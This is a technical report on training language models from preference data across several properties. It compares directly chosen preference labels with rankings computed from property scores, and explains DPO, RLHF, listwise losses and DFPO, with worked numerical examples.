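# Direct preference labels and score-based rankings for aligning language models to several properties

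## What are the two kinds of label, and how does a language model learn from them?

A conversational language model is usually trained in three stages. It first learns to predict text, then imitates good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learns from judgements about which answers are better (preference learning). In the last stage, developers try to make the model helpful, truthful and harmless at the same time. This report calls each of these qualities a *property*; papers also use aspect, attribute, objective or dimension.

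Annotators, who may be people or other language models, can label answers in two ways. They can compare two answers and pick the better one, or they can score each answer on every property, and a formula then turns the scores into a ranking. The two methods can rank the same two answers differently, so a model can learn opposite preferences depending on which method was used.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) prints several models' answers to a question about the best time of day to take vitamin D supplements. Response A says in two sentences to take them in the morning or afternoon and to ask a professional about the dose. Response B recommends the morning or early afternoon, explains why, and mentions research in favour of large weekly doses, all in three paragraphs. GPT-4, acting as annotator, gave A a 3 and B a 5 for following the instruction. Everything else in this table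 is invented for the example.

| Property | Score of A | Score of B | Choice when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3 | 5 | B |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 3 | A |
| Honesty | 4 | 4 | A |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 4 | B |
| Mean of the four | 3.75 | 4.00 | |

An *overall preference label* is an annotator's choice of the better response, all things considered. Someone who distrusts the advice about weekly doses may well pick A. *Per-property preference labels* are the choices in the last column, one for each named property. The numbers in the middle are *property scores*, and their mean is an *aggregate score*. A *score-based ranking* orders the responses by aggregate score, which here puts B first. If truthfulness counted double, A would win by 4.0 to 3.8, so the ranking depends on the formula as well as the scores. The example is a *conflicting pair*, meaning that each response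 is preferred on at least one property.

A score's meaning depends on the written scale used to assign it. In the rating guide of *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of scored answers, an answer rated 3 for correctness may be missing a little information but contains nothing misleading, while an answer rated 2 mixes correct and incorrect information. Averaging the scores therefore counts a drop from 4 to 3, where some information is missing, the same as a drop from 3 to 2, where some information is false.

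A preference label is "direct" if it records the annotator's own comparison rather than one calculated with a formula. But in direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, "direct" means that the method trains the language model without first building a separate model of the annotators' preferences. DPO can train on either kind of label.

### From a preference pair to a trained model

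Both kinds of label can end up in the same format, the *preference pair*: a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and one marked rejected. To learn from such pairs, a method needs some assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between two hidden scores:

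$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal hidden scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Adding ten to both responses' hidden scores doesn't change the preference between them, so a pair carries no information about whether both responses are good or both are bad. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Property scores do record the absolute level, so they distinguish a 5 against a 4 from a 2 against a 1, but a formula that reduces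 them to chosen and rejected discards that information.

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes two steps. Developers first train a *reward model*, a model that gives a response a number predicting how it would fare with the annotators. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Training lowers the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, so the chosen response has to come out ahead. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model grades them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher grades. The objective for this second step is

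$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the language model for departing from how it behaved before this stage. Without this penalty, the model could start producing unusual text for which the reward model's grades are unreliable.

A reward model can also learn from the size of the gap between two scores, which a preference pair alone doesn't record. Cui and colleagues rescaled this gap and subtracted it, as a margin, from the difference in rewards inside the logistic function. Training therefore pushes the rewards further apart when the annotated scores are further apart. For datasets that recorded only which response was preferred, they had to set the margin to zero.

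DPO reaches the same objective without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ at reasonable cost. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model itself. Write $u(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for each response. The DPO loss is then

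$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
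- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

The quantity $u(y)$ works as an implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if less likely.

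Each training step computes the probability of both responses under both models and compares the two implicit rewards. It then changes the parameters to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A weight scales this change according to how wrong the current ordering is. At the start, the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight falls to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward leads by 2 and rises to 0.88 when it trails by 2. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. The weighting also means that a pair with a mistaken or debatable label keeps a large weight for as long as the rest of the training favors the opposite ordering.

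DPO is sensitive to the choice of $\beta$. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned two models of 7 billion parameters on pairs derived from GPT-4's scores. Earlier projects had used a $\beta$ of 0.1, but the best values were 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other. At 0.005, the second model broke down. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit reward of the model based on Mistral 7B was higher for the better response in 72% of held-out pairs, but the model gave that response the higher plain probability in only about half. DPO changes a model's probabilities relative to its starting point, so a correct ordering of implicit rewards does not guarantee that the model will give the better response the higher probability.

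DPO takes less compute than PPO because it needs no reward model and generates no text during training, but it learns only from a fixed set of responses. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks, doing better at coding, safety and reasoning but worse on truthfulness. Studies of label types mostly use DPO or a variant, so their results may not fully apply to PPO.

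Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, write the DPO loss in a form that makes the role of the label easy to see. Let $Y$ be 1 if the first response is the better one and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the first response wins. The loss for one pair is then

$$-Y \log q - (1-Y)\log(1-q)$$

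The label enters the loss as a single bit, whether it comes from a person's overall choice, a choice on truthfulness alone or a comparison of two mean scores. The loss does not depend on which of these produced the bit. With several properties, each property $k$ has its own bit $Y_k$, and a pair is conflicting when two of its bits differ. Training on all of these bits requires an extended loss or a way to combine updates.

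Researchers run DPO on both kinds of data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, trained on UltraFeedback, where the labels come from GPT-4's scores, and on Preference-Dissection, where people chose between two responses. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so we can't learn much from the benchmark results about which kind of label is better.

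### From overall comparisons to property scores

Early RLHF for language models relied on overall comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues trace the approach through translation, summarisation and story-telling to general instruction following. It is appealing partly because people often find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to write a good one. The HH-RLHF dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022, pairs one preferred response with one rejected response.

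Ratings of separate properties existed before 2023, but for narrow tasks. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, for example, people rated accuracy, coverage and coherence as parts of a summary's quality. In 2023 the practice spread to general conversation. Open Assistant, a volunteer project, combined rankings with ratings for quality, creativity and humour. The UltraFeedback and HelpSteer datasets followed in October and November.

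The last two datasets score properties separately for different reasons. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, objected that an overall preference doesn't show why one response is better, so a model may learn an accident of the data, such as a liking for long answers. Cui and colleagues, in *UltraFeedback*, split the judgement into properties mainly to make the annotator's task less ambiguous. *UltraFeedback* uses GPT-4 to score responses because people are slow and expensive, whereas Wang and colleagues found such annotations hard to trust unless humans validate them afterwards.

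Comparisons can also separate the properties. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, kept the older comparison format but asked for separate comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The three datasets behind most of the evidence

| Dataset | Size | Properties | Annotator | Form of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, four responses each | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 | Scores from 1 to 5 |
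| HelpSteer | 37,120 responses to about 10,000 prompts | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | About 200 people in the United States | Scores from 0 to 4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 response pairs from 44,600 prompts | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 28 people, working jointly with AI | Comparisons, per property and overall |

The responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of 17 models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, with four models drawn at random for each prompt. For each property, GPT-4 received all four responses at once, along with a written description of every score level, and had to give a reason for each score. Its scores are therefore partly comparative, because it could compare the responses while grading.

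UltraFeedback also includes an overall score from 1 to 10 for each response. GPT-4 gave this score in a separate request, at the end of a critique of that response alone. Papers that train on the "overall" version of UltraFeedback use this score. A pair built from these scores is not an overall preference label, which records a choice between two answers, though it is easy to mistake for one. The dataset also does not deliberately cover harmlessness, since Cui and colleagues did not set out to include safety conversations.

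HelpSteer's annotators rated each response independently of the others. The responses all come from one in-house model with 43 billion parameters, so they are more alike than UltraFeedback's. Helpfulness, one of the five properties, is close to an overall rating. Correctness correlates with it at 0.85 and coherence at 0.63, but complexity and verbosity only at about 0.25. Whether a more verbose or complex answer is better depends on the prompt, so taking a plain mean of all five scores relies on the questionable assumption that higher scores are always better. Wang and colleagues did not need that mean, because they trained their model to produce answers with requested property scores instead of training it on preference pairs.

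PKU-SafeRLHF has direct labels for an overall choice between responses, which weighs helpfulness against harmlessness, and for a separate choice on each property. It has no graded score for helpfulness. The closest it has to one for harmlessness is a label on each response as safe or unsafe, with three levels of severity and 19 categories of harm. Annotators used those safety labels as a basis for the overall choice, which may have pushed them towards the safer response.

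None of the three datasets has both a full set of property scores and a directly chosen winner for the same pair. Researchers who want to compare the two kinds of label on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer have to simulate the choice, usually by picking the response with the higher score. This simulated choice always agrees with the scores, even where a real annotator might have picked the other response, such as the short answer about vitamin D.

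## How is a ranking computed from several property scores?

After an annotator scores each response on each property, a formula puts the scores on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up to rank the responses. Training uses either one preference pair from the ranking or the whole ranking.

Suppose an annotator marks three responses out of 5. Response A gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness, B gets 3 and 4, and C gets 4 and 4. The order depends on the weights:

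| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on truthfulness | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | C, then A and B tied |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | A, C, B |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 | C, B, A |

If helpfulness has weight $w$ and truthfulness has weight $1-w$, A's aggregate score is $2+3w$, B's is $4-w$, and C's is always 4. A ranks above B when $w$ exceeds 1/2 and above C when $w$ exceeds 2/3. B never ranks above C, because C is just as truthful and more helpful. Changing the weights can reverse the order of only a conflicting pair.

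A and B tie under the seemingly neutral choice of equal weights, because their order reverses at exactly that point. An annotator who compared them directly might well prefer one. Such ties are likely when scores are coarse. The mean of four whole-number scores from 1 to 5, as in UltraFeedback, can take only 17 different values.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

If one property is scored from 0 to 4 and another from 1 to 10, adding the scores gives the second property more influence. A shared scale doesn't fully solve this, because influence also depends on how much the scores vary. If nearly every response gets a 4 or 5 for truthfulness while helpfulness ranges from 1 to 5, helpfulness decides most of the rankings even when the two are weighted equally.

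In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) standardise each property's scores by subtracting their average over the training data and dividing by their standard deviation. Only the division affects the order. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for truthfulness. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every difference in truthfulness, so equal weights on the standardised scores amount to weights of 1/3 on helpfulness and 2/3 on truthfulness in the original scores. B now beats A, even though the original scores and the stated weights are the same as before.

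Standardising is therefore a choice of weights. It stops a property with widely spread scores from dominating the ranking, but it also magnifies small differences on a property where most responses score about equally well, some of which may be annotator noise.

With a weighted sum, great helpfulness can also make up for poor truthfulness. Multiplying the scores makes this harder. The products are 10 for A, 12 for B and 16 for C, so A comes last. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses multiplication to combine attributes of answers on programming forums, such as their popularity and how closely they match the question. It multiplies the gaps between two responses instead of the scores themselves, so a tie on one attribute cancels any difference on another. Under that rule, C's lead over B in helpfulness would not count,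 because the two are equally truthful.

### Learning the weights from people's choices

Developers can set the weights by hand or fit them to overall preference labels. Go and colleagues do the latter with what they call a compositional preference model. A language model scores each response on 13 properties, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and the length of the response can serve as a fourteenth. After standardising the scores, they fit a logistic regression to pairs for which they know the preferred response:

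$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k \big[s_k(y_1) - s_k(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_k(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on property $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the fitted weight of that property. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of property scores as the hidden score. If the fitted weights in the example were 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for truthfulness, A would lead C by $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and the model would predict a 60% chance that an annotator prefers A. With fitted weights, unlike weights set by hand, the size of a lead also indicates how likely an annotator is to prefer the leading response.

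The approach needs both property scores and choices between responses. In this experiment, a language model supplied the scores, and the choices came from two existing datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. SHP contains answers to questions posted online. Go and colleagues sampled 20,000 examples from each and compared their model with an ordinary preference model, which learns to predict the choice directly from the text. Each preference model picked the best of 16 responses from a small language model. Claude 2 then compared the pick with a random response from the same 16.

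| Preference model | Wins on HH-RLHF | Wins on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, scores from GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, scores from Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary, built on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows that use Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The compositional model leads by 15 points on HH-RLHF, but on SHP its lead is smaller than the standard errors of around 4 points. The version that uses GPT-3.5 does better still, but GPT-3.5 is a stronger model, and Go and colleagues ran that version only once. These results date from 2023 and use Claude 2 in place of human judges. They only cover picking responses, since nobody trained a language model on the resulting rankings.

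The compositional model was also more stable. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each kind of preference model on separate sets of 10,000 examples and compared the scores the copies gave to the same responses. The compositional copies agreed much more closely, and needed only about 500 examples to do so. They have only 14 weights to fit, so random variation in the training data affects them less.

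However, the fitted weights depend on which model gives the scores. On HH-RLHF, the largest weight was 0.25 for helpfulness when GPT-3.5 scored the responses, and 0.42 for whether the response takes account of the context when Flan-T5-XL did. The human choices were the same in both cases, so the weights partly reflect how well each model can judge each property, not just what people value.

### What one pair leaves out

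To run standard DPO on UltraFeedback, developers have to reduce four scored responses to two, a step known as binarisation. They usually mark the response with the highest score as chosen and draw one of the other three at random as rejected.

Four responses make six pairs, so the rule keeps one in six comparisons, or about 64,000 of the 384,000 across the dataset. Training uses only two of the four responses to each prompt.

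A pair of chosen and rejected responses also doesn't record how far apart their scores were. In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make A the chosen response. The rejected response is equally likely to be C, which scores 0.1 lower, or B, which scores 0.8 lower, and DPO treats both pairs the same way. The margin that Cui and colleagues used in their reward model requires the scores, which a binarised dataset may no longer include.

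The pair also doesn't record which property caused the gap. At equal weights, C is the chosen response and scores 0.5 higher than both A and B. Its lead over B comes entirely from helpfulness, while it beats A because it is more truthful, despite being less helpful. A model trained on C over A could learn to be more careful with facts or just to be less helpful, because the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

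*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair as an extreme ranking target, with all of the probability on the chosen response and none on the rejected one. It adds that no single number per response can represent which responses are better on every property. When neither of two responses is better on every property, their aggregate scores still have to put one ahead or make them equal. Training on a longer list doesn't help if the order still comes from aggregate scores.

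### Training on the whole list

To learn from a full ranking, a method needs a probability for the whole order. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model in this way. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response out of all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $y_1$ to $y_K$ are the responses from best to worst and $s_1$ to $s_K$ their hidden scores, then

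$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

If responses A, C and B have hidden scores of 4.1, 4.0 and 3.3, A comes first with a probability of 0.42. C then beats B with a probability of 0.67, so the order A, C, B has a probability of 0.28. If all three scores were equal, that order would have a probability of 1/6, or 0.17. With only two responses, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

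A list version of DPO uses the implicit reward $u(y)$ as the hidden score and trains the model to make the annotated order more probable. Rafailov and colleagues derived this version but ran no experiments with it. The property weights do not appear in the loss and affect training only through the order that the developers computed beforehand.

The same is true of PRO, which Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. PRO trains the model to favour the top response over all the others, then removes that response and repeats the step with the rest until the list runs out. The loss has the Plackett-Luce form, but the hidden score is the average log-probability per token and there is no reference model. PRO also trains the model to imitate the top response, so that it keeps writing fluently.

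Song and colleagues offer an optional way to make training reflect the size of the gaps. They divide the model's score for each lower response by a temperature, which is 1 divided by the gap between that response and the current top response. If the gaps came from the aggregate scores of 4.1 for A, 4.0 for C and 3.3 for B, the temperature would be 10 for C and 1.25 for B, so training would push A away from B much harder than from C. In their experiments, the gaps came from a reward model's scores. The temperatures improved results considerably with the ranking loss alone, and somewhat when they added imitation.

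Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, make the loss of gap sizes their main objection to earlier list methods. Three responses with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 have the same order as three with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so a loss that depends only on order treats the lists identically. Their own method, LiPO-λ, applies the DPO loss to every pair in the list and multiplies each pair's loss by

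$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its position when the model in training ranks the list. The first factor grows with the gap between the labels. For the top and bottom responses, it is about 50 times larger in the widely spaced list than in the narrow one. The second factor gives more weight to pairs that involve the top of the list, a practice taken from search engines, where the first few results matter most. Pairs with equal labels drop out, whereas Plackett-Luce training needs an order even for ties. To use LiPO-λ with several properties, developers would put the aggregate score in place of $\psi$, so the property weights would influence the size of the gaps as well as the order.

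Liu and colleagues tested these losses on lists of eight responses. They simulated the labels with a reward model trained on people's choices. Each label was a response's average chance of beating the others. PaLM 2, a language model from Google, then compared the trained models' responses with reference responses.

| Loss | What it uses | Wins, Reddit summaries | Wins, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
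| Matching each label by squared error | Label values, one response at a time | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| DPO on all pairs | Order | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | Order | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | Order, gaps and positions | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Modelling the whole order with Plackett-Luce worked no better than training DPO on all pairs from the same list. Using more pairs helped, and most methods improved when the list grew beyond two responses. LiPO-λ's lead is small on the summaries and clearer on dialogue. Human raters also preferred it, choosing its summaries as the best of three in 40% of cases, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce.

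It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the gaps. Fixing either factor of the weight at a constant made the results worse, which suggests that both contribute. Liu and colleagues also trained on OpenAssistant, where people had ranked three responses without scoring them, so the labels were evenly spaced and carried no information about gaps. LiPO-λ still came first, with 27.1% against 25.5% for DPO, but the test had only 155 prompts, so the difference amounts to two or three of them. Liu and colleagues did not try labels made from property scores, and a half-point difference between two of GPT-4's mean scores may measure a gap less reliably than a reward model's estimated chance of winning does.

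*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) presents a later listwise loss that optimises a standard search-engine measure of ranking quality. The method reportedly outperforms earlier pairwise and listwise methods, and it also relied on a reward model to order the responses.

### Moving the weights into the loss

All of these methods combine the properties before training starts. The alternative is to keep a separate ranking target for each property and combine them in the loss. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) do this in *COS-DPO*, a method also known as HyperDPO. For each property $k$, they turn the scores of the listed responses into shares $p_i^{(k)}$ that add up to one. The loss is then

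$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\sum_k w_k \sum_i p_i^{(k)} \log \frac{e^{u(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{u(y_j)}}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of property $k$. The fraction is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that response $i$ is the best in the list.

Ren and colleagues developed the method partly for product search at Amazon, where different product categories call for different priorities and retraining for each set of weights takes a lot of computation. They therefore draw new weights at random at each training step and give them to the model as an input. After training, a user can change the balance by giving the same model different weights. Ideally, varying the weights produces the whole Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one property without getting worse on another. A weighted sum of losses can reach all of the front only if the front has no inward bends.

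Sun and colleagues' version, λ-DPO, mixes the per-property shares using the weights and then computes a single loss. Their appendix shows that this loss equals the weighted sum of separate losses, so the weights enter in the same place as in COS-DPO.

Mixing shares can give a different winner from averaging scores. The shares are often computed with the softmax function, which makes each share proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. For helpfulness, this gives A 0.67, B 0.09 and C 0.24. For truthfulness, A gets 0.06 and the other two get 0.47 each. With equal weights, the mixed shares are 0.36 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.36 for C, with A very slightly ahead of C. The mean score put C first and A level with B. Averaging the scores favours a response that does fairly well on both properties, like C, while mixing the shares also favours one that scores well above the others on a single property.

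Sun and colleagues also draw random weights during training, and say users can change the weights later without retraining. But in their printed loss, the model does not receive the weights as an input. The loss is linear in the weights, so averaging over evenly drawn random weights is the same as setting them all equal. Without the extra input that COS-DPO has, it isn't clear what a user could adjust.

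Their experiments also raise doubts about how much the weights matter in practice. They trained a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with labels based on GPT-4's scores, and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. Putting all the weight on any one property gave between 45.5% and 45.8%, and equal weights gave 46.2%. The model trained only on honesty scored 27.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while the one trained only on instruction following scored 28.0%. Perhaps GPT-4's scores for the different properties agree on most responses. These benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning, may also be unable to detect the difference.

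### Do trained models reproduce the ranking?

The details of the formula matter less if the trained model doesn't rank responses in the computed order. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the publicly available models they tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, did so on fewer than 60% of examples in common preference datasets. For UltraFeedback, they counted an example as correct only if the model put all four responses in the right order, which a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

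Length explains some of the low figures, because models assign lower probabilities to longer responses, which annotators tend to prefer. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, the four tuned models in the comparison ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by plain probability and 53% to 54% after a correction for length. A model trained perfectly on the true preferences would typically have ranked over 90% correctly by plain probability.

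Those models may not have trained on these datasets, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO on HH-RLHF, where people had chosen between two responses. By the time the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

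If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 when $c$ is 10, and below 0.01 when $c$ is 50. Long responses can easily produce gaps as large as 50 because log-probabilities add up over every token. The pairs that were hardest to correct were indeed much longer than the easy ones.

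A model can still write better responses without reproducing the order. Chen and colleagues tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 prompts. Early in training, the model ranked more pairs correctly and GPT-4 preferred more of its responses. Later, the model's ranking kept improving, but GPT-4 preferred fewer of its responses. They trained models of at most 7 billion parameters on only one dataset, so larger models may behave differently.

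## How do methods train on a separate preference label for each property?

The simplest method is to merge the pairs labelled for each property, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, into one dataset and run ordinary DPO on it. If the labels for two properties disagree on a pair, that pair appears twice, with opposite responses marked as chosen.

Pooling treats each label as a vote for the better response overall, without recording how much better it is. Suppose response A's hidden score is 6 higher than response B's on truthfulness, but 1.5 lower on both helpfulness and instruction following. Averaged over the three properties, A's score is higher by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would pick A 99.8% of the time when judging truthfulness, but only 18% when judging either of the other two. With equally many labels for each property, A gets just 45% of the votes. DPO fits that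 percentage, so the trained model's implicit reward is 0.18 higher for B.

The order flips because truthfulness contributes at most one vote in three, however large A's lead is. With only two equally common properties, the order within a single pair can't flip, but pooled DPO still learns the wrong gap. For leads of 4 and −1, it learns a gap of 0.51 instead of the average, 1.5.

With more than two responses, the result also depends on which responses are in the dataset. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, in an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit any scores, training on conflicting labels ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar result for DPO. In its example, two equally common types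 of user disagree, and raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses which of the other two DPO ranks higher. Both works are about groups of people who disagree, but the argument also holds if each property takes the place of a group.

Counting votes may be a reasonable goal in itself. A developer who wants the highest average reward over the properties needs a different loss.

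### Correcting for the other properties

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, derive such a loss. They assume that each of $n$ properties has its own hidden reward $r_k(x,y)$, and that the labels for property $k$ depend on that reward alone. The goal is the RLHF objective with the average reward in place of a single one:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

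The result behind DPO applies to any reward, including this average. For the best model, the average reward therefore equals the implicit reward $u(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k(x,y) = u(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Each label concerns only one property, so the next step is to solve for that property's reward:

$$r_k(x,y) = n\,u(y) + n\beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{j \neq k} r_j(x,y)$$

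In the Bradley-Terry model, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel as they do in DPO. Write $\Delta u$ for the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and $\Delta r_j$ for the same difference in the reward for property $j$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(n\,\Delta u - \sum_{j \neq k} \Delta r_j\Big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the pairs for all properties, and $k$ is the property on which the annotator labelled the pair. Zhang and colleagues call this direct fine-grained preference optimization (DFPO). They call the second term, including its minus sign, the preference divergence. It is positive when the other properties, taken together, favour the rejected response. (Some proofs in their appendix print the term with the opposite sign, but the derivation gives the form above.)

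In the first example, the correction lets a single value of $\Delta u$ fit the labels for all three properties. That value is the target, $\Delta u = 1$, which is A's average lead across the properties. For truthfulness, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $3 \times 1 - (-1.5 - 1.5) = 6$, which is A's true lead on that property. For helpfulness, it is $3 \times 1 - (6 - 1.5) = -1.5$, which is also correct.

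The correction changes how much each pair counts in training. As in ordinary DPO, a pair's weight is $\sigma$ of minus the expression inside the loss. Suppose there are two properties and the model has just started training, so $\Delta u = 0$. If both responses score equally on the other property, the weight is 0.5, as usual. If the rejected response scores higher by 1, the weight falls to 0.27, and if the chosen response scores higher by 1, it rises to 0.73. All these weights are then multiplied by 2, the number of properties.

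Now suppose A leads by 3 on helpfulness and B leads by 1 on truthfulness, and the pair has a label for each. In pooled DPO, the two copies of the pair start with equal weights and push in opposite directions, so they cancel. With the correction, the copy that favours A has a weight of 0.27 and the copy that favours B has a weight of 0.05, so training moves towards A, which has the higher average.

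### Where the other rewards come from

To compute the correction, developers need to know how far apart the two responses are on properties for which the pair may have no label. Even a full set of per-property labels would show only which response is better on each property, not the size of the gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small reward model on each property's labels and use it to predict the gaps on all the other pairs. The method thus uses property scores, but they come from a trained model rather than an annotator.

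Those scores have the same scaling problem as score-based rankings. Reward models also tend to favour long responses, so Zhang and colleagues balance the training pairs by length and add a length penalty. They then divide the predicted gaps by a quantile of their sizes and limit the results to between -1 and 1. With two properties, this limit would keep the starting weights between 0.27 and 0.73. The rescaling makes the properties comparable, but the derivation assumes gaps on the original Bradley-Terry scale, so the corrected loss no longer corresponds exactly to the average reward.

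Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the predicted gaps directly harm the model's updates, so they mainly use the preference divergence to choose which pairs to keep for ordinary DPO. Unlike this report, they define conflict as a disagreement between a property's label and the true overall preference. They attribute most such conflicts to poor data rather than to real trade-offs between properties. If a trade-off is real, a low weight means that the label's property has been outweighed on that pair, not that the label is bad.

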